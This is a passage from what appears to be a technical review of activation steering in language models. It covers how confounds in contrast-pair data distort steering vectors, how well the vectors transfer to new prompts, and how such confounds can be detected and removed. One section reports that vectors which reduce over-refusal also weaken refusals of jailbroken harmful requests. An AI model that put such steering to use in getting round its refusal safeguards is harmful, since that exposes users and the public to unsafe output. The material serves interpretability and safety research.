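| Variance of steerability on original and on changed prompts | 0.535 | 0.341 |
| Change in unsteered behaviour and success of transfer | −0.26 | −0.46 |
| Change in unsteered behaviour and similarity of the vectors | −0.63 | −0.86 |

Datasets that steered well on the original prompts tended to steer well on the changed ones, but average steerability fell, particularly in Qwen. The correlation between the two models' steerability also fell, from 0.769 to 0.586. This suggests that the model matters more once the prompts change, although Tan and colleagues still treat steerability as mostly a property of the dataset.

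To measure transfer, they divided the steerability of a vector from prompts $A$ on prompts $B$ by the steerability of a vector computed from $B$ itself:

$$\text{relative steerability}=\frac{s(v_A,B)}{s(v_B,B)}$$

A value of 1 means the transferred vector works as well as one made for the new prompts. Transfer was worse where the model's unsteered logit difference changed more between the two kinds of prompt. This concerns Tan and colleagues because people often want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show. However, the relation is weak, accounting for about 7% of the variation in ranks for Llama 2 and 21% for Qwen (calculated by squaring the correlations).

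The vectors themselves also became less alike as the unsteered behaviour changed, and this relation was much stronger. A confound probably didn't cause this, because the added instruction appears in both prompts of every pair and so cancels out. An interaction is more likely, in which the instruction changes how the model represents the difference between the two answers.

Even a correlation of 0.891 leaves room for individual failures, because a rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets. If every steerability fell by 1, the correlation would be perfect, yet every dataset that began between 0 and 1 would now steer backwards. A single dataset can also fail completely without much effect on the total. If $d_i$ is the change in rank of dataset $i$ among $n$ datasets, the correlation is

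$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose the dataset ranked tenth of 40 drops to last place and the others keep their order. Its rank changes by 30, and the 30 datasets below it each move up one place, so $\rho=1-6\times930/63{,}960\approx0.91$. This is higher than both measured correlations. Each dataset's steerability is also an average over its questions, which hides reversals on single inputs.

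The changes were also mild. The test questions still ended in two lettered options, so a confound tied to that format would have persisted throughout.

### New wording and new models

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) changed the wording of the whole prompt. The study covers 12 small tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, its plural or its Spanish translation, in six models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each task has eight templates, including "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". For each template, Nadaf subtracted the average activation on prompts without worked examples from the average on prompts with them, then used the resulting vector to steer bare prompts in the other seven templates.

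Most vectors carried over well. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy stayed at 0.74 for opposites, rose from 0.85 to 0.89 for plurals and fell from 0.89 to 0.79 for past tenses. Spanish translation fell the most, from 0.83 to 0.66, which Nadaf traces to a few templates that gave weak vectors in the first place. Across the six models, a vector's accuracy on its own template predicted its accuracy on others well, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. Whether the new template was in the same style as the old one, such as a question or a formula, made no measurable difference.

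The linear model predicts this, because both averages come from the same template and its wording cancels. But the accuracies are optimistic. They are the best over all layers and at least eight strengths, while someone who deploys a vector has to choose the layer and strength in advance. A plural is also much simpler than a refusal, which can take many forms.

The same procedure can work in one model and fail in another. When the task was to name a broader category, such as "animal" for "dog", Nadaf's vectors reached an accuracy of 0.90 in the base version of Gemma 2 9B but only 0.09 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

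Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found similar variation across up to 36 models from 14 families. They tested relatives of CAA, not CAA itself. One, the function vector in its original form, adds up the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Another, the task vector, replaces an activation in a bare prompt with one from a prompt that contains five worked examples. Neither subtracts a negative set. (They also tested DoLa, which compares a model's predictions at different layers and uses no steering vector.)

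On 11 word tasks, function vectors with standard settings were rarely as accurate as five worked examples in the prompt. They reached 90% of that accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. A search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised the share to 52%. For task vectors, the share was 35%. Da Silva and colleagues found no general pattern in the models' architectures that explained the differences.

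A confound in the prompts can explain why the same prompts give a good vector in one model and a poor one in another only if the models represent the confound or the task differently. Differences in ability between the models may account for some of the variation, since Nadaf's vectors worked better on tasks that a model could already partly do from a bare prompt (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87).

### From multiple choice to free text

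Tan and colleagues write that free text is the setting that ultimately matters. They used multiple choice because it gives an objective score, and they cite earlier work in which results in the two settings generally agreed. Newer results show that this agreement depends on the behaviour being steered.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) computed CAA vectors for seven behaviours in four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. The vectors were dependable in multiple-choice tests, shifting the average probability of the target answer by 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings and by 0.124 on new ones. Raj then had the models answer 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the answers from 0 to 4 without being told which were steered.

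| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (stating invented facts) | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions, which fits Gao and colleagues' results for written answers.

If a model responds linearly, reversing the vector reverses the effect, so half the difference between the two steered scores estimates the part of the effect that depends on the vector's sign. This is 0.71 for sycophancy, 0.13 for refusal and zero for hallucination. The average of the two steered scores minus the unsteered score estimates the part common to both directions, which is −0.23 for sycophancy, −0.24 for refusal and 0.22 for hallucination. The split is rough because the two directions could have different strengths. A confound with a linear effect can't raise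 hallucination in both directions. General disruption is a better explanation, especially as Raj discarded 12 of 288 sets of answers, all from Llama 3.1, because at least one answer in each never ended.

The hallucination vectors still worked when the questions changed. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, seven of eight conditions moved in the intended direction when the models chose between two answers. The same vectors had no consistent effect in free text, so the answer format seems to matter more than the questions. Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings, so the scoring may also be part of the reason for this difference.

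Researchers can instead build the vector from free text. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) appends full correct and incorrect answers to questions without listed options and records the activation at the last token. In free-text tests, the difference of means ranked first among the compared methods on most datasets and second, behind a classifier, on the rest. This ranking doesn't show how well a multiple-choice vector would have done on the same prompts.

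In free text, however, no single token stands for the answer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) considers recording the activation before the answer begins, at its last token, or as an average over all its tokens. The last token can reflect whether the behaviour lasted to the end. The average captures the behaviour as the model expresses it, but steering acts on single tokens. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a classifier to fit its vectors to such averages, so it plots them side by side with single-token activations.

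### A new subject or a longer conversation

Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either natural language processing or politics and tested each vector on the other subject. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 conditions, but the confidence interval excluded zero in only nine. Among nine conditions in which the vector clearly worked on its own subject, a median of 46.5% of the effect carried over to the other.

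The subject cancels within each pair, so it is unlikely to be the confound. Instead, the direction for agreeing with someone about politics may differ partly from the direction for agreeing about a technical claim. Under the assumptions used earlier for reversals, and if the two directions have equal length, the share that carries over is the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 0.465 would put them about 62 degrees apart.

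Steering can also fail in a different way as conversations get longer. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts in 20-turn conversations, with follow-up questions that required remembering earlier turns. They chose the settings on the opening turn. The share of replies that were both fluent and about the concept fell from 36% to 10% with CAA, which they attribute to repetitive loops. It fell from 93% to 80% with their own method and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt that asked for the concept, so some decline occurs even without a vector.

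A confound could contribute to these loops, but a simpler explanation is that steered text builds up. Each steered reply becomes part of the next prompt, and the altered activations stay in the model's memory. A steering strength that is tolerable for one answer may therefore be too high after ten. Testing the vector in conversations of several lengths would show this effect, which single-answer tests would miss.

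### A side effect that appears only on new prompts

A vector can keep its intended effect on new prompts and still cause harm on them. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered four models to refuse fewer harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. For one of their methods, difference of means, the negative set contained refusals of these requests, and the positive set contained answers to both these and ordinary requests. They also added refusals of harmful requests to the positive set to keep the vector from weakening those refusals.

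They then tested harmful requests with and without a jailbreak, which is text designed to bypass a model's refusals. The table gives results before and after steering with the difference of means. Safety is 1 minus the harm score from a model trained to detect harmful content.

| Model | Alarming but harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
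| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Safety under jailbreaks fell in every model, although tests using only plain harmful requests would have suggested that the vectors were fairly safe. Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations and found that a jailbreak moves harmful requests much closer to harmless ones. They argue that a vector that increases compliance along the direction from harmful to harmless will also increase it for disguised harmful requests. This resembles the "Yes" in the risk-taking example, because looking harmless went with being harmless in the training data but doesn't under a jailbreak.

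However, a vector with no confound could produce part of this result. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B handled nearly all plain harmful requests safely but only about half of the jailbroken ones, so a small shift in the odds could make many more of the jailbroken responses unsafe. Steering cut the odds of a safe response by a factor of about 2.4 on plain requests and 3.3 on jailbroken ones, so the drops of 4 and 28 percentage points reflect fairly similar effects. The same holds for Llama 3.2 3B, where the factors are 2.8 and 3.4. It doesn't hold for Gemma, where steering roughly doubled the odds of a safe response on plain requests and halved them on jailbroken ones.

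Four other methods, including a linear classifier and a vector trained directly on compliant answers, also made all four models less safe under jailbreaks, so the problem isn't specific to averaging either.

### What else causes side effects?

If a vector contains part of another behaviour's direction, it will push the model towards that behaviour too, so side effects are a possible sign of a confound. They are very common. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* reports tests of vectors for about 50 of 67 behaviours in each of three models. A judge model scored every answer on all 67. On average, each vector significantly changed the scores for 22 to 33 other behaviours, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects depend on what the vectors contain and not just on the size of the push.

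One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Many vectors made answers either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or terser. A shared confound could cause this. If prompts that express a behaviour generally call for fuller answers than prompts that suppress it, most of the vectors will also encode elaboration.

But some behaviours naturally overlap. A thorough answer will usually explain more than a brief one, even if the vector contains only thoroughness. This overlap probably doesn't fully explain the side effects, because the strongest pattern in the models' unsteered answers accounted for only 9 to 10% of the variation. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects.

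The model's later layers can also produce side effects even when the vector is clean. The size of an effect depended mainly on which behaviour was measured and much less on which vector was added, so some behaviours seem to shift easily whatever the researcher steers. Effects between two behaviours were also often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases.

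Confounds could explain opposite signs, because each vector has its own training data. For example, the thoroughness prompts might also encourage caution, while the uncertainty prompts might also encourage short answers. A simple overlap between the two vectors can't explain opposite signs, because the overlap is the same in both directions.

Steering too strongly is another cause. Raj chose strengths that kept the estimated loss on three standard benchmarks within three percentage points, allowing for sampling error. Accuracy still fell by about 10 points on average on school maths problems that weren't used to choose the strengths, although the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and stronger steering tended to make this worse (rank correlation 0.82).

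*AutoLexSteer* (2026) separates wanted from unwanted effects by testing a refusal vector on harmful requests, where it should increase refusals, and on unrelated prompts, where it should change nothing. If refusals rise on the unrelated prompts, the vector acts too broadly, but either a confound or excessive strength could be the cause. To find out which, a researcher could balance the suspected feature in the training data, recompute the vector and steer again at a strength that has the same effect on the target behaviour as before. If the side effect disappeared, a confound would be the likely cause. If it remained, the researcher would need to examine the strength, or how the model itself links the two behaviours.

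## Can a bad vector be recognised before it is used?

A researcher can recognise some bad vectors before steering with them. Simple statistics of the training activations predict fairly well whether a vector will change a model's multiple-choice answers, so she can use them to detect when the examples have no common direction. These statistics don't reliably expose confounds, because a confound also separates the positive set from the negative one and often improves the score they give. To find confounds, she needs to examine the features of her texts or test the vector on texts that don't follow the pattern in the training data.

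### Three measures of separation

Three measures compare the average difference between the two sets with the variation around it. The first is directional agreement, which Braun computes as the average cosine similarity between the single activation differences $\Delta_i=a_i^+-a_i^-$ and the steering vector $s$:

$$\bar c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s\cdot\Delta_i}{\|s\|\,\|\Delta_i\|}$$

The agreement between the pairs' differences and their average is 1 if all the differences point the same way. If the differences are all $r$ times as long as their average, the agreement is $1/r$. By this rule, the ratios Braun measured correspond to an agreement of about 0.5 in the datasets that steered best and less than 0.25 in those that steered worst. Even $N$ differences with nothing in common score about $1/\sqrt N$, because each one is part of the average it is compared with. That is 0.06 for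 250 pairs but 0.32 for 10, so a small dataset can look more consistent than it is.

The second measure is the discriminability index $d'$. Projecting an activation onto the steering vector turns it into a single number $p$, its position along the vector. The index divides the distance between the two average positions by the typical spread within a set:

$$d'=\frac{|\bar p^{\,+}-\bar p^{\,-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(\operatorname{var}(p^+)+\operatorname{var}(p^-)\big)}}$$

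At a $d'$ of 1 the two sets overlap heavily, and at 4 they barely touch.

The third is the signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the summed variances of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|s\|^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariance matrices of the two sets, and the trace of each is the total variance used in the earlier examples. The ratio can be tiny because it includes variation in every direction, whereas $d'$ includes only variation along the vector. With a vector of length 1 and a total variance of 100 in each set, the ratio is 0.005.

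### How well do they predict steering?

On Braun's 36 multiple-choice datasets, both directional agreement and $d'$ had statistically significant rank correlations with three measures of how well steering worked, namely each dataset's steerability rank, the average change in the logit difference and the share of anti-steerable inputs. The positive and negative activations formed two separate clusters along the vector in an easily steered dataset but overlapped in a poorly steered one.

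Separation along some other direction is less informative. Braun also fitted two linear classifiers to each dataset's activations, and these could fully separate the two sets even in an example that steered badly. With only 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate the points under almost any labelling. Perfect classification of the training activations is therefore very weak evidence that the vector will steer.

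In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested more models and more kinds of data, using six chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 multiple-choice datasets (26 on personality and attitudes, five on truthfulness and seven on safety). For each dataset and layer, they computed a CAA vector and the separation measures on half of the questions, then measured steerability on the other half. Across all models, datasets and layers, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, which accounts for about 58% of the variance.

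| Measure | Correlation with steerability, lowest and highest model | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

(Manifold capacity depends on how few random dimensions are enough to tell the two sets apart. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences effectively occupy.)

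The last column compares datasets at the same layer, so it is the most useful for judging whether a behaviour can be steered at all. The column before it compares layers within a dataset, which helps with choosing which layer to steer.

Part of the correlation is probably built in. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not scale their vectors to a common length, so a longer vector changes the activations more at every strength, and its squared length is also the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio. Under the assumptions used earlier for reversals, the average effect of a vector is exactly $\|s\|^2$. On the personality datasets, squared length alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, and in the smaller Qwen model it predicted steerability better than the full ratio did (0.67 against 0.58). In the two Llama models, length alone had correlations of only −0.03 and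 0.12, while the full ratio reached 0.70 and 0.65. Dividing by the variance therefore adds information in some models. Repeating the test with vectors of equal length would show how much predictive power remains without the built-in part.

### The simulation behind the measures

To find out why separation predicts steering, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations with a known true direction. Each activation was a sum of one target feature and 20 to 120 active background features, in 512 to 5,120 dimensions. The target feature was stronger on average in the positive examples. Over 6,000 runs with 400 pairs each, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the computed vector and the true direction. They suggest that the ratio predicts steering in real models because it tracks how closely the vector matches the behaviour's direction.

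The linear model gives nearly the same result without a simulation. With $n$ independent examples in each set and a total variance of $\sigma^2$ in each, the expected squared length of a balanced vector is $\|v\|^2+2\sigma^2/n$. The second term is noise, and its share of the total is about $1/(n\,\mathrm{SNR})$, so

$$\cos(s,v)\approx\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{n\,\mathrm{SNR}}}$$

When $n$ is fixed at 400, the cosine can only increase as the ratio increases, so we should expect a high rank correlation.

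But both this derivation and the simulation assume balance. In the appendix, the background features have the same distribution in the positive and negative examples, so none of the 6,000 runs contains a confound, and only noise can turn the vector away from the true direction. The 0.91 is therefore good evidence that the ratio detects noise, but no evidence that it detects imbalance.

### Fifty behaviours with no correlation

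Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no similar relation. They built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits and the personas of pirates and public figures. Each vector came from five prompts that elicit the behaviour and five that elicit its opposite or a neutral answer, with 20 questions per prompt. GPT-4.1 scored the steered answers for the trait from 0 to 100. Across the behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with the average trait score, and a rank correlation of −0.122. They conclude that practitioners cannot rely on easily computed vector statistics to choose steering strengths.

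With fifty points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which is compatible with a weak correlation but not with one of 0.7.

The two studies measured different things, though. Bas and Novak did not divide the separation by the variance, so their measure resembles the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio. Even this comparison is uncertain, because they describe the measure in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between trait scores. Raw length is a poor guide to quality because noise makes a vector longer. In the chemistry example with balanced topics, the expected squared length is 9 with 25 examples per set and 1.08 with 2,500, so the worse vector is almost three times as long. Bas and Novak also found that with more training examples, the raw difference shrank and steering improved.

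Bas and Novak's outcome was also harder to predict. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how fast a logit difference changes as steering strength increases, on questions in the same format as the training data. Bas and Novak measured how much of a trait a judge found in free text. Their score reflects the level of the trait rather than the change the vector caused, so a chat model that is already agreeable can score well for agreeableness even if the vector has almost no effect. The score also rose with steering strength at first, then fell as the text became incoherent, so a long vector can score badly because it steers too strongly.

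In Llama 3.1 8B, which both studies include, the length of the vector alone predicted almost nothing (−0.03 in Bhattarai and Alhanai, −0.045 in Bas and Novak). These figures are not directly comparable, because the first pools all the model's layers and the second uses only layer 15. Activation differences can be far longer in late layers than in early ones, so pooling may hide a relation that exists within each layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai's rank correlation for length in that model was 0.49, but Bas and Novak found no such relation by rank either.

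These results are compatible, but they don't establish a general rule. Signal-to-noise ratio predicts steering on multiple-choice questions, while raw separation does not predict trait scores in free text. The missing experiment is to compute the signal-to-noise ratio for Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours and compare it with the change in the judge's scores. Until someone runs it, a good ratio is only weak evidence that a vector will work in free text, where vectors that work on multiple-choice questions can fail.

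### A confound can improve the score

In the earlier chemistry example, the topic imbalance raises the steering vector's squared length from 1 to 1.81 and leaves the variance within each set almost unchanged. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore rises by 81%, and directional agreement rises by about a third, while the vector's cosine with the behaviour's direction $v$ falls from 1 to 0.74.

The table also includes the extreme case, in which all of the refused requests and none of the answered ones are about chemistry. It assumes unlimited data and a $d'$ of 2 when the topic is balanced.

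| Chemistry in refused and answered requests | Cosine with $v$ | Signal-to-noise ratio, relative to balanced data | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% and 40% | 0.74 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.32 | about 10 | 6.3 |

The worst vector gets by far the best scores. A feature present in every positive example and absent from every negative one increases the distance between the sets without adding variation within them, which improves all three scores.

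The middle row shows that $d'$ can behave differently from the other two. Chemistry still varies within each set in that row, which spreads the activations along the confounded vector and lowers $d'$. But the drop isn't a dependable warning, because the same imbalance would have raised $d'$ to 0.61 if it had started at 0.5. A researcher also sees only the final number, and she can't use it to tell a partial confound from a behaviour that the model represents weakly.

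In Braun's experiments, adding instructions to the prompts raised directional agreement, but the resulting vectors steered no better than those from plain prompts. The wording of the instructions always differed between the two sets of prompts, which likely explains the higher agreement.

A low score is more informative than a high one. It suggests that the vector is mostly noise or that the differences from individual pairs disagree, and either problem will probably make the vector unreliable. A high score means only that the two sets differ consistently in something, which may not be the intended concept.

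### Checking the texts for imbalance

A researcher can measure imbalance directly for any feature that she can label or count. The usual statistic is the standardised mean difference, which has the same form as $d'$ but uses the feature's values in the texts instead of positions along a vector:

$$\mathrm{SMD}_k=\frac{\bar f_k^{\,+}-\bar f_k^{\,-}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(\operatorname{var}(f_k^+)+\operatorname{var}(f_k^-)\big)}}$$

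The standardised difference for chemistry is $0.3/0.474\approx0.63$. A feature that appears in 60% of one set and 40% of the other scores 0.41. Statisticians who compare treated and untreated patients often take any value above 0.1 as a warning. By that standard, the check would also catch small imbalances like those that added up to a large confound earlier.

The statistic doesn't depend on how strongly the model represents a feature. A feature that appears in 3% of the positive texts and 1% of the negative ones scores 0.14, which is above the usual limit. But if its direction has length 3, it adds only $0.02\times3=0.06$ to the vector. To see what a flagged feature contributes, the researcher can compute a separate vector for it from texts that all show the same behaviour, then take that vector's cosine with the steering vector.

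Matched examples still need to be checked. In a related kind of experiment, Guo, Du and Chen (2026, *Beyond Importance*) replace part of a model's activation on one prompt with the same part from another. They choose the second prompt from the ten nearest neighbours of the first, based on the model's output score and the contributions of its layers. They warn that this matching doesn't guarantee balance on features of the prompts themselves, such as syntax, entity type or factual domain, any of which might affect the result. They therefore diagnose the remaining imbalance and repeat the analysis with reweighted data. Steering researchers could do the same for their contrast pairs with little extra work.

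Any balance check can miss a confound, because researchers can compute standardised differences only for features they have thought of.

### Reversing the confound

For a second check, the researcher only needs to suspect which feature is to blame. They collect new texts in which that feature goes with the opposite behaviour, and measure how far apart the two sets lie along the vector.

In the chemistry example, the distance between refused and answered requests along $s=v+0.3u$, measured by dot product, is $1+2.7\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the imbalance in the test data. On requests like the training data, $\delta$ is 0.3 and the distance is 1.81. On reversed data, with chemistry in 40% of the refused requests and 70% of the answered ones, $\delta$ is $-0.3$ and the distance is 0.19. A clean vector would give 1 both times. The test uses recorded activations, so the researcher can run it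 before steering.

Gao and colleagues ran a steering version of this check by giving the answer options new letters. They found a dependence on letters that had not been visible in the original format.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit as the overlap condition. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method can't recover either one separately. The reversed test supplies cases where two concepts change separately, when such cases exist, but they are scarce for refusal and harmfulness.

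### Independent datasets and random vectors

Comparing vectors from independently built datasets can expose a confound that nobody has guessed. Suppose two vectors both contain the behaviour's direction $v$, and each also contains a different confound, orthogonal to $v$ and to the other confound. The cosine between the vectors is then the product of their cosines with $v$. If each has a cosine of 0.74 with $v$, they have a cosine of about 0.55 with each other. If the noise is small, a researcher who measures 0.55 can conclude that at least one vector contains something other than the behaviour, or that the behaviour has no single direction.

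High similarity is weaker evidence, because the datasets may share a confound. Two collections of harmful and harmless requests written by different people could give almost identical vectors that both contain harmfulness. The most similar of Braun's vectors came from prompts that shared most of their format. The comparison is more useful when the datasets differ in as many ways as possible, for example quiz questions from one source and written conversations from another.

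Comparing a steering vector with random vectors of the same length tests only whether any push of that size would have had the effect. In the stricter test described earlier, the harmfulness direction's apparent influence on Llama 3.1 8B's answers about harm disappeared under this control. But the control can't expose a confound. A random direction in thousands of dimensions has almost no component along the behaviour, so even the vector with a cosine of 0.32 would normally outperform it. A better control for a confound is a vector of equal length that points along the suspected feature. If a pure chemistry vector also raises refusals, the researcher can't attribute the whole effect to the behaviour's direction.

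### What does successful steering prove?

A vector that passes these checks and steers well may still not be the model's own direction for the behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that behaviour alone can't show that it is, because infinitely many other vectors would have had the same effect.

The argument starts from a linear approximation. For a small push, the model's output scores $o$ change by

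$$o(h+\alpha v)-o(h)\approx\alpha Jv$$

where the Jacobian $J$ is a table of how much each output score changes when each number in the activation $h$ changes. Now take any direction $v_0$ that has no effect on the output, so that $Jv_0=0$. Then

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv$$

and steering with $v+v_0$ gives the same output as steering with $v$. Multiplying $v_0$ by any number gives another such vector.

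The paper lists three mild assumptions: the model is smooth enough for the approximation, the prompts vary enough for different levels of a trait to produce different activations, and steering has some effect on the output. The proof also requires a direction with no effect, which is harder to establish. A model has more output scores than numbers in an activation, so in principle every direction could matter. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, so $v_0$ must have no effect on any of them. If only 60 directions mattered on each prompt, but a different 60 each time, about 70 prompts would be enough to cover all 4,096 dimensions.

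The paper reports that activations from 200 prompts vary appreciably in only 57 to 63 directions in Llama 3.1 8B, and offers this as evidence that many directions are ineffective. But 200 prompts can't produce variation in more than 199 directions in any model. Steering along a direction in which activations rarely vary may also affect the output strongly, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't verify the link between low variation and ineffectiveness.

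Its main experiment adds random vectors at right angles to the steering vector. It covers five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, with 50 contrast pairs per trait. Classifiers rated the steered text, and the addition changed the ratings by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which the paper counts as negligible. (In another test, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the paper attributes to noisy classifiers.)

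Adding a random vector as long as the steering vector moved the next-token scores 54 to 105% as much as steering itself had. A direction with no effect would not have moved them at all. The paper instead compares this addition with replacing the steering vector by a random one, and finds that the addition moves the scores 27 to 53% less. But replacement also removes the steering vector, so it should have a larger effect. For formality in Llama, steering moved the scores by 119 and the addition by 64. If the two effects are at right angles, replacement should move the scores by $\sqrt{119^2+64^2}\approx135$, which is close to the measured value of 137.

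So the experiment shows that different vectors can produce the same rating for a trait while producing different outputs. For a researcher worried about confounds, this is more troubling than identical outputs would be, because her vector may contain a large component that her test of the behaviour doesn't detect, as with the chemistry in the refusal vector.

The paper also compares each difference of means with the leading principal component of the same activations. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the ratings of the steered texts differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Very different directions may steer equally well, or neither vector may have changed the trait much. The comparison includes no unsteered text, so it can't rule out the second explanation.

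Joshi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without relying on ineffective directions. They distinguish a control handle from a represented concept. If the model refuses more often as a researcher increases the steering strength, she has found a handle, meaning an intervention that changes refusal on the prompts she tested. The claim that the model represents refusal along this vector is stronger, because it requires that the model itself use the direction to determine whether it refuses. A vector can be a good handle and still mix several concepts, or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

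A review of 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals found that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the method had shown. It suggests three kinds of further evidence that a vector represents a concept. The vector should keep working on other kinds of prompts, its effects should be specific, and changes along it should combine with the model's other computations as expected for that concept.

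Joshi and colleagues argue that even when a vector works, nothing indicates when it will stop working, which is a serious gap in safety applications. A vector that works for steering may also be unreliable for reading activations. A component that has no effect on the output does no harm in steering, but it will still distort a measurement of how close the model is to refusing.

Zhao and colleagues' appended question about harm can be used to test the stronger claim that a vector represents refusal. A vector that combines refusal and harmfulness can steer refusal, but it may also change the model's answer to that question. A researcher making the stronger claim would have to show that her vector does not change the answer.

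## Can the confounds be removed?

A researcher can remove a confound almost entirely if she knows what it is and can vary it separately from the behaviour. If she knows the confound but can't vary it, she can subtract its direction from the vector, but this also removes any part of the behaviour that shares that direction. If she doesn't know what the confound is, she has to use a general filter, which relies on an assumption about how confounds differ from behaviours. The filter with the best benchmark results scores 75% to 151% higher than a plain difference of means on one test, although that test doesn't measure confounds directly. When the behaviour has different directions on different inputs, she needs more than one vector, because cleaning a single vector doesn't help.

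### Matching and reweighting

Matching and reweighting both require a label for the confound on every example. To match on topic, a researcher pairs refused requests with answered ones on the same topic, discards any left unpaired, and computes the difference of means on the rest. Suppose she has 1,000 requests in each set, and chemistry makes up 70% of the refused ones and 40% of the answered ones. She can form 400 chemistry pairs and 300 others, so she keeps 70% of her data. Matched pairs are easier to check by eye than the weights in the earlier chemistry example, but matching wastes more data than reweighting.

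Both methods act before the subtraction, so they don't alter the behaviour's direction as long as the balanced feature is separate from the behaviour, but often it isn't. For example, most refusals contain an apology and few compliant answers do. Balancing apologies removes them from the vector, which is a loss if the researcher counts apologising as part of refusing.

Balancing a consequence of the behaviour is also risky. If disagreeing with a user takes more words than agreeing, balancing answer length gives most weight to unusually long agreements and unusually short disagreements. The resulting vector reflects unusual examples of sycophancy and may work worse on ordinary ones.

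### Crossing every request with every reply

In a crossed design, the researcher combines every value of one feature with every value of another, so neither can predict the other. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, did this for refusal. They paired each of 100 harmless Alpaca instructions with each of 100 refusal openings to make 10,000 positive texts, then paired the same instructions with 100 compliance openings to make the negative set.

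Write the activation for request $i$ with opening $j$ as

$$a_{ij}=c+\rho_i+\tau_j+\eta_{ij}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the request's contribution, $\tau_j$ is the opening's, and $\eta_{ij}$ is whatever depends on the combination. Every request appears 100 times on each side, so the average of $\rho_i$ is the same in both sets and cancels exactly. The difference of means is

$$s=(\bar\tau^{+}-\bar\tau^{-})+(\bar\eta^{+}-\bar\eta^{-})$$

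(One appendix of the paper defines the vector as this difference, while another describes the first principal component of the activation differences. The exact cancellation applies to the difference of means.)

The 10,000 texts on each side are worth far fewer independent examples. Suppose that of 100 units of variance in each set, 60 come from the request, 30 from the wording of the opening and 10 from the combination. The request variance cancels, the wording averages over only 100 openings, and the combinations average over all 10,000 texts. The expected squared length of the noise is therefore

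$$\frac{2\times30}{100}+\frac{2\times10}{10{,}000}\approx0.60$$

About 330 independent examples per set would give the same noise. Most of the remaining noise comes from the openings, so writing more openings would reduce it, but adding more requests would have little effect.

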